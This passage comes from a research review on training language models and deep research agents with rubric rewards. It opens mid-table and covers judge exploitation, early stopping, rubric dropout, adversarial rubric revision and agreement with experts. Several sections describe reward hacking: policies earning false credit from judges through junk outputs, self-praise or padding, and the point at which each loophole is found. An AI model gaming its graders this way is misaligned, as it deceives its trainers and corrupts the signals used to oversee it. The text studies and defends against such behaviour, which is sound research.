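| A fixed format | 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner if good responses already tended to contain it. Ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the good work, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Six runs are too few to show that this holds generally. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4.

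Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first shortcut before training began. They used mathematics problems, with a judge model comparing the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some judges accept junk, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn to produce junk only if it sometimes does so already and the judge accepts it. The researchers combined the two in a measure called exposure:

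> exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Each training step had 256 responses. If 4% of them contain a pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern's exposure is about 6.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of responses has an exposure of about 2.3, so training should reinforce the first pattern more despite its lower acceptance rate.

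Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to emerge was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and the policy's habits alone identified it in two. A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. The policy exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

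All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where GRPO gave a false pass an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern in two runs, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

These results come from a small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had taught to produce the patterns. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained any of them, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. A policy probably needs no such preparation to earn false credit under a rubric, because policies often meet half of a compound criterion from the start, whereas they rarely answer with a lone bracket.

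### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, switching to the strong judge reduced false credit and raised the final HealthBench score from 0.277 to 0.316. Overall quality, rated without a rubric, also fell less, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in science, though, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

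Price limits how far developers can take this remedy, because the judge has to grade every attempt. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, only for periodic checks. On science questions, scores from the stronger judge peaked near step 200 and then fell by more than 20 points, while scores from the weaker judge kept rising. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges could not make their scores move in opposite directions.

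A developer can use such checks to stop training near the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the signal is how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly so, and with the weak judge it did not indicate when to stop.

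This signal can detect a decline in how well the policy follows the rubric, but not a flaw in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the last checkpoint, although graders without the rubric preferred the original model. Searching the training record for new behaviors might catch more. Wang and colleagues built an agent that did this without access to which feature earned the bonus, and it estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Each of their runs contained only one added bias, so ordinary training records may be much harder to interpret.

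### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes the reward instead of the judge. At each step, it removes a random share of a rubric's criteria, and it removes the same ones for every attempt in a group so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, graded by the stronger judge on HealthBench's hardest questions and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

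| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping an ordinary run at its peak would have given a higher score than training to the end with dropout, especially in science. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop. Even with dropout, 37.2% of the medical criteria were credited by the weaker judge but not by the stronger one, compared with 40.4% without it.

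Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, since nearly every result comes from a single run. The exception is medicine with a 4-billion-parameter model, which has two runs with half the criteria dropped. Those runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the ordinary run, so only the first showed a gain.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and the software independently drops each one half of the time, both are missing in only a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore tested dropping similar criteria together, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points across subjects and model sizes. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, but comparing the earlier pair of runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

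Dropout cannot supply a missing criterion. If no part of the rubric penalises padding, no random selection from it will either.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in a rubric in advance. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks until the revision adds a check on the continent.

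When tested on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, the revised rubrics scored that one higher 77.1% of the time, with ties counting as half, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria barely changed, so longer checklists don't explain the improvement. Asking a model to describe possible faults without writing an actual response raised accuracy to only 71.7%.

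Policies trained with the revised rubrics scored highest on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure adjusted for length or style. But GPT-4.1 graded all of them, and the study did not measure false credit during training, so the researchers call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. The method may also miss gradual padding, because the attacking model has to produce a response that substantially fails the task. A somewhat overlong answer does not fail that badly, but a policy can drift toward longer answers over hundreds of steps.

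### What human graders could settle

Most of the evidence on whether the trained policies improved comes from other language models. Lyu and colleagues could check mathematics answers with a program, but medical advice can't be checked that way, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well their graders agreed with human experts. The experts had judged whether responses by older GPT-4 models met about 3,200 criteria in medicine and about 3,200 in science. The table gives each grader's agreement with the experts as a macro-F1 score, which gives the two labels, met and not met, equal weight and is 100 for perfect agreement.

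| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' marks support the ranking of the two training judges. They also raise some doubt about the claim that 15% to 28% of new credit from the strong judge was false, because that judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel could be wrong. The paper treats its exploitation rates as conservative because they require a unanimous panel, but three models can make the same mistake.

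The experts only marked individual criteria, and no person compared the trained policies with the original model. That comparison matters most for the finding about overall quality, where the same three models gave opposite results depending on whether they had the rubric. Doctors could compare the two sets of medical responses without knowing which model wrote each one, which would take about 83 hours for all 500 pairs at ten minutes per pair. Their choices would show whether the longer answers are worse for patients or just score badly under the panel's instructions.

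## Training deep research agents on open-ended reports

A deep research agent searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. Developers can train it on short questions with one right answer, which are easy to grade, or on requests for reports, which have no answer key. Both kinds of training can use the same search tools, so this field shows unusually clearly what agents fail to learn when developers choose the task that is easier to check.

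Most openly released research agents learned from short questions, according to *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, instead trained an open model directly on report writing, using rubrics that changed as the model changed.

### What short questions leave out

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, includes a question about which two scientists first isolated the bacterium *Azotobacter salinestris* from saline soils. A program can check the answer by looking for the names Page and Shivprasad. One of DR Tulu's long requests is for a detailed overview of theories and models of AI in education, supported by recent scholarly work, and a program could not determine whether that report is good by looking for a list of names.

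Developers can assemble short-answer training sets from existing question-and-answer collections. For DR Tulu's supervised training stage, Shao and colleagues used several such collections, including HotpotQA, and had GPT-4.1 write 916 more questions in the style of BrowseComp. GPT-5 attempted the questions with search tools. The researchers kept an attempt if it followed the required format and its final answer either overlapped almost completely with the reference answer or, according to a judge model, meant the same thing.

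Such questions can require a lot of searching. GPT-5 made an average of 8.6 tool calls on the BrowseComp-style questions, compared with 3.1 and 3.5 on its two sets of report requests. But a grader that looks only at the final answer leaves out much of a researcher's work:

- Scope: the question already determines what the answer must contain, whereas the writer of a report has to decide what deserves space.
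- Weighing sources: a correct name earns full marks whether the agent found it in a scientific paper or on an unreliable website.
- Synthesis: the agent never has to explain why two studies disagree.
- Citation: the answer passes even if the agent names no source.

To see how much each kind of example contributed, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of their starting model on only the long examples or only the short ones. Leaving out the long examples substantially lowered scores on every report benchmark, while leaving out the short ones hardly changed report scores but made short answers worse. The short set was smaller (about 5,800 examples, compared with 10,250), but size probably doesn't explain the difference, because training on just 5% of the full mixture improved reports substantially. The experiment used imitation, so it doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning on short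 answers.

### How DR Tulu's rubrics change during training

DR Tulu started as Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 worked examples of searching and answering, most of them written by GPT-5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 report requests and no short questions.

Before this second stage, software searched the web or a collection of papers for each of about 5,000 requests, and a language model turned the results into initial criteria. The other 4,000 requests came from Gunjal and colleagues' data and already had rubrics. These initial criteria stayed in use throughout training, while others came and went at each step:

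1. The policy writes eight reports for each of 32 requests, using live search tools.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the request, all eight reports, the material the policy found and the existing criteria. It then proposes up to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are sufficient.
3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The software combines these marks into a weighted score and updates the policy with GRPO.
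4. The software removes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps at most five, choosing those with the widest spread of scores.

A new criterion can be positive or negative. If two of the eight reports on AI in education mention a trial that found no benefit from a tutoring program, a positive criterion could reward reports that discuss that trial. If several reports copy sentences from their sources so that the citations match perfectly, a negative criterion can penalise the copying.

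The rubric writer has an advantage over the policy because it sees the results of all eight searches, and this makes its criteria more specific. For example, a specific criterion might name the benchmarks a report should mention rather than ask it to "discuss benchmarks". Shao and colleagues used a language model to classify the criteria and found that 22% of those written without search results were specific, compared with 56% of those written with initial search results and 52% of those added during training.

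The removal rule limits the amount of grading and focuses it on criteria that separate the reports. But it may also keep criteria that the judge marks erratically, because erratic marks also produce a wide spread. And once all eight reports avoid a fault, the rule removes the criterion against it, so later reports with that fault go unpenalised until the rubric writer notices it again.

Shao and colleagues added three smaller rewards. One is for the correct format, and another rises with the number of searches, up to three. The citation reward combines two measures:

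> citation reward = 0.6 × average support score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the agent really retrieved

The support score for a claim with a citation depends on whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. A claim that needs a citation but lacks one scores 0, and a claim that doesn't need one scores 1. Suppose a report makes four claims. One has full support (1), one has partial support from a relevant source (0.67), one needs no citation (1) and one lacks a citation it needs (0). The average is 0.67, so if every cited source is real, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.80.

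The run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours. More GPUs would not have made it faster, because the search services limited how many requests the agent could send.

### Results on report benchmarks

The table gives scores on four benchmarks. SQAv2 tests summaries of scientific literature, ResearchQA covers academic questions in many fields, and DeepResearch Bench tests reports on general subjects. HealthBench scores can be negative because harmful content loses points.

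| Agent | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1 | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

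(The paper prints 53.9 for the fine-tuned model, but its four scores average 54.5.)

ASearcher and Search-R1, 7-billion-parameter agents trained mainly on short answers, did very badly at reports. Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model whose training also focused on short answers, did much better. DR Tulu scored slightly higher than OpenAI's Deep Research product, which averaged 64.9, though some of the OpenAI product's scores came from samples of 100 questions. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

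Fine-tuning DR Tulu to imitate stronger systems, mainly GPT-5, accounts for 22.6 points, or about two-thirds, of its improvement over Qwen3-8B with search tools. Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards added another 11.1 points.

### Citations, prompts and other differences

Much of DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch across the four benchmarks comes from citations. Half of the SQAv2 score measures citations, and Tongyi's reports had none, so it got zero for that half. On the content half, DR Tulu averaged 95.6 and Tongyi 93.0. If SQAv2 counted only content, DR Tulu's overall lead would shrink to about 5.8 points.

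The missing citations are a fault, since readers need them to check a report. They are also consistent with verifiability bias, because short-answer training doesn't reward an agent for citing sources. But a citation score of zero doesn't mean an agent searched badly or wrote a poor report.

An agent's score also depends on how it is set up to write. WebThinker, another open agent, averaged 28.9 in its default mode and, with no further training, 50.2 when software led it through a fixed report-writing procedure. Its default answers on SQAv2 averaged only 92 words. A habit of answering briefly may also explain some of the short-answer agents' low scores. If so, the habit persisted even though Shao and colleagues asked those agents for full reports.

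ASearcher and Search-R1 also started from an older Qwen model and weren't trained on GPT-5's reports, as DR Tulu was, so the difference between 14.9 and 65.6 doesn't isolate the effect of rubric rewards. The 11.1-point gain is a better guide because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. But it doesn't show how rubrics compare with short-answer rewards, since no copy of the fine-tuned model received the same amount of reinforcement learning on short questions.

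### Which qualities improved

The two benchmarks with separate scores for particular qualities give a more detailed picture.

| Quality | DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | DR Tulu after | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQAv2: required content | 81.4 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| SQAv2: relevance | 91.0 | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| SQAv2: citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 | No citations |
| SQAv2: citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 | No citations |
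| DeepResearch Bench: comprehensiveness | 36.3 | 44.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepResearch Bench: depth | 35.3 | 44.5 | 34.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench: following instructions | 45.5 | 49.4 | 46.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench: readability | 39.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 |

Citations, which had their own reward, improved most. Comprehensiveness and depth also rose a good deal, but readability rose by only 2.9 points, which fits the earlier finding that rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. Readability also stayed below that of Tongyi, an agent trained mainly on short answers, so training on reports does not automatically improve every quality a good report needs.

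Citation quality may also have dropped when citations stopped earning a reward. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off at step 650, because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help, then turned it back on at step 3,350 after citations got worse. In a separate test from step 650 to step 1,300, leaving the reward off didn't lower the average score, which was 61.2 compared with 60.6 with it on. Both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test doesn't show that they could have learned to cite without it.

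The changing rubrics made a fairly small difference. Training with only the initial criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points on average, though the gap widened over time. Random rewards did worse than either method, so reinforcement learning with just any reward would not have produced the gain. Using Qwen3-8B instead of the GPT models as both rubric writer and judge lowered the average after 1,000 steps from 59.6 to 58.3, so the method doesn't seem to need a judge much stronger than the policy.

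After training on reports, the average score on three sets of short questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3, with most of the gain on WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information within websites. Yin and colleagues similarly found that chat training improved performance in mathematics. If practice at reports also improves short answers, trainers have less reason to prefer short questions, though these remain much easier to grade.

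The study comes closest to an expert evaluation with a set of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Medical experts had agreed on the key facts for each question, but GPT-4.1, rather than the experts, graded the reports by checking whether they contained those facts and supported them properly. DR Tulu supported its claims well, but systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini gave more correct final answers.

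### Deriving the question from the evidence

DR Tulu's training starts with a request and then determines what a good report should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and divides it into smaller and smaller questions, keeping only those that the documents can answer. This produces an evidence tree of about 55 questions. A language model then works upwards from the most specific questions, writing both a research request and the criteria for grading it.

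Suppose the topic is coral reefs. One branch might lead from restoration to transplanting, and then to how many transplanted corals survive. The final request could ask for an assessment of ways to restore damaged reefs, and one criterion could require the report to include the survival rate given in the documents. Requests have seven criteria on average. About 58% of the criteria require particular facts, and the rest concern reasoning, such as whether the report compares the options.

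The researchers also began with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned it on only 200 examples, and then trained it with GRPO on nearly 9,000 requests. During training, the agent searched a fixed local collection of documents, which made each task repeatable, as a cloned website does. Live search results vary. When Shao and colleagues sent the same query to Google twice in quick succession, only 7.7 of the top ten results matched on average. After a week, 6.0 did.

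DeepRubric's agent averaged 68.3 on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench after about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues say this matches DR Tulu, but they compare it with a version from training step 1,900, which scored 68.2. The finished DR Tulu averages 69.8. Doubling the number of training requests raised DeepRubric's score to 69.4. Its efficiency is still impressive, though the 13-fold reduction in GPU-hours probably comes partly from faster local search. DeepRubric generated about a seventh as many reports during training as the earlier version of DR Tulu.

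To isolate the effect of the criteria, the researchers kept the requests the same and trained each version for 75 steps. The version trained on criteria from the evidence trees averaged 67.1, compared with 64.8 for criteria a model wrote from the request alone and 63.3 for criteria it wrote after a search. Shao and colleagues had found that criteria written after a search did better than those written without one, by 1.1 points, so it is uncertain whether searching before writing a rubric helps.

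In a more direct test, the researchers changed three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each of 750 reports. Scores based on the evidence trees were higher for the original report in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for scores based on rubrics written after a search. This is good evidence that the trees help a grader catch factual errors, but little evidence that they help a grader judge whether a report covers the right topics or explains them clearly.

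Deriving the request from the evidence also introduces verifiability bias, because the software writes questions that its documents can answer rather than starting with what people want to know. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such requests may represent real use poorly, especially where the work involves private data or rapidly changing information. For example, a company deciding whether to enter a new market may need a report because nobody has published the answer.

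### Learning criteria from experts' choices

Human preferences can supply information that is missing from documents. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same request. For each pair, at least three experts from a group of 16 chose the report they preferred overall. The researchers then trained a model to write rubrics. The model received a reward of +1 if its rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise, with smaller adjustments for format and a judge's opinion of the rubric.

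They then used the rubrics to train agents based on Tongyi DeepResearch. The table shows how often each kind of rubric favoured the experts' choice, and how the agent trained with it scored on DeepResearch Bench.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement with experts' choice | Overall score | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Not applicable | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 | 45.4 |
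| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| Model trained on experts' preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 | 50.8 |

General criteria predicted which report experts preferred no better than chance. The rubric writer trained on preferences did better than GPT-5, and the agent trained on its rubrics improved much more than the one trained on GPT-5's rubrics, with readability rising by 6.3 points compared with 2.0. Experts may notice presentation problems that a language model leaves out of its rubrics.

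All these agents used a workflow that kept a separate memory, plan and draft. With the same learned rubrics but a simpler workflow, the agent scored 45.2 instead of 49.3, so the benefit of the rubrics may depend on the workflow. Judge models also graded the reports on DeepResearch Bench, so the experts' preferences influenced the training but not the final grading.

Even the best rubrics gave the higher score to the report that experts preferred in only 65.7% of pairs. The task was hard, because the researchers had removed obviously faulty reports before asking for preferences, and two experts agreed on only 71.4% of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for the rubric writer. But the rubric writer has to predict the majority choice of a panel, which is usually easier to match than one expert's choice, so it could probably improve by more than the gap between the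 two figures suggests.

Experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. A rubric writer trained on majority votes will learn the majority's taste even where a sizeable minority had good reasons to disagree.

### Whether rubric scores match experts' views

All four benchmarks in the DR Tulu study use rubrics and judge models, so they measure quality in much the same way as the training does. Newer benchmarks, such as *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research for everyday life and work, also use rubrics and judge models.

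Training and evaluation can also share a judge, as when GPT-4.1-mini graded DR Tulu both in training and on ResearchQA. But reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score by only 7.2 points on ResearchQA, compared with 16.0 on SQAv2, which uses a Gemini judge, so overfitting to the training judge can't explain the whole gain.

The reward was still an unreliable guide to benchmark scores. When Shao and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and began reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B, the resulting model earned a higher training reward than DR Tulu but scored much lower on the benchmarks. Within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

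Studies that check individual criteria tend to find high agreement between judges and people. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators reviewed a judge's marks and explanations for 254 criteria from DeepResearch Bench and found the mark reasonable in 97.5% of their verdicts. Seeing the judge's explanation before deciding may have influenced them. They also assessed the marks one by one, so the result doesn't show whether the better report gets the higher total score.

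*DRBench Pro* (2026) compares scores for 72 whole reports, from six agents on 12 tasks, with independent assessments by experts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.70 and 0.75 on the three dimensions it measured. If there were no ties, the scores and the experts would put about 13 of the 15 pairs of agents in the same order. This agreement is much higher than Lv and colleagues' 65.7%, but the six agents probably varied more in quality, and were therefore easier to rank, than the pairs of carefully filtered reports in that study.

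*DRBench Pro* also found that judges agreed with people more when they marked a criterion as met or not met than when they chose from three options. DR Tulu's judge could give half marks, and DeepRubric's used a five-point scale. Finer marks help GRPO distinguish between reports, but some of the extra distinctions may be noise.

Giving each report one overall score seems less reliable. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that this often produced ties or ranked clearly different reports in the wrong order. Judging a report on features outside the core rubric accounted for 63.5% of errors, while a preference for length or visual organisation accounted for only 7.7%. Ties and reversals would directly weaken training with GRPO.

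People's verdicts can also depend on the rubric. In *ReportLogic* (2026), annotators agreed more often about which report was better overall when they had criteria written for the particular question. Using such criteria also makes their judgments less independent of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of models reversed its preferences when it judged without the rubric, so experts who judge without one provide a more demanding test. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) uses another safeguard in part of its study, having experts write questions on subjects they know intimately and judge the answers themselves.

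*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents working on open scientific problems, examined what experts criticise when they review papers. Its rubrics covered about 97% of the major weaknesses the experts identified, and the automatic grading agreed with the experts on about 80% of those. The criticisms the rubrics missed were concentrated in papers where experts raised the most points. One expert complained that papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings", a complaint that would be hard to turn into a rubric criterion.
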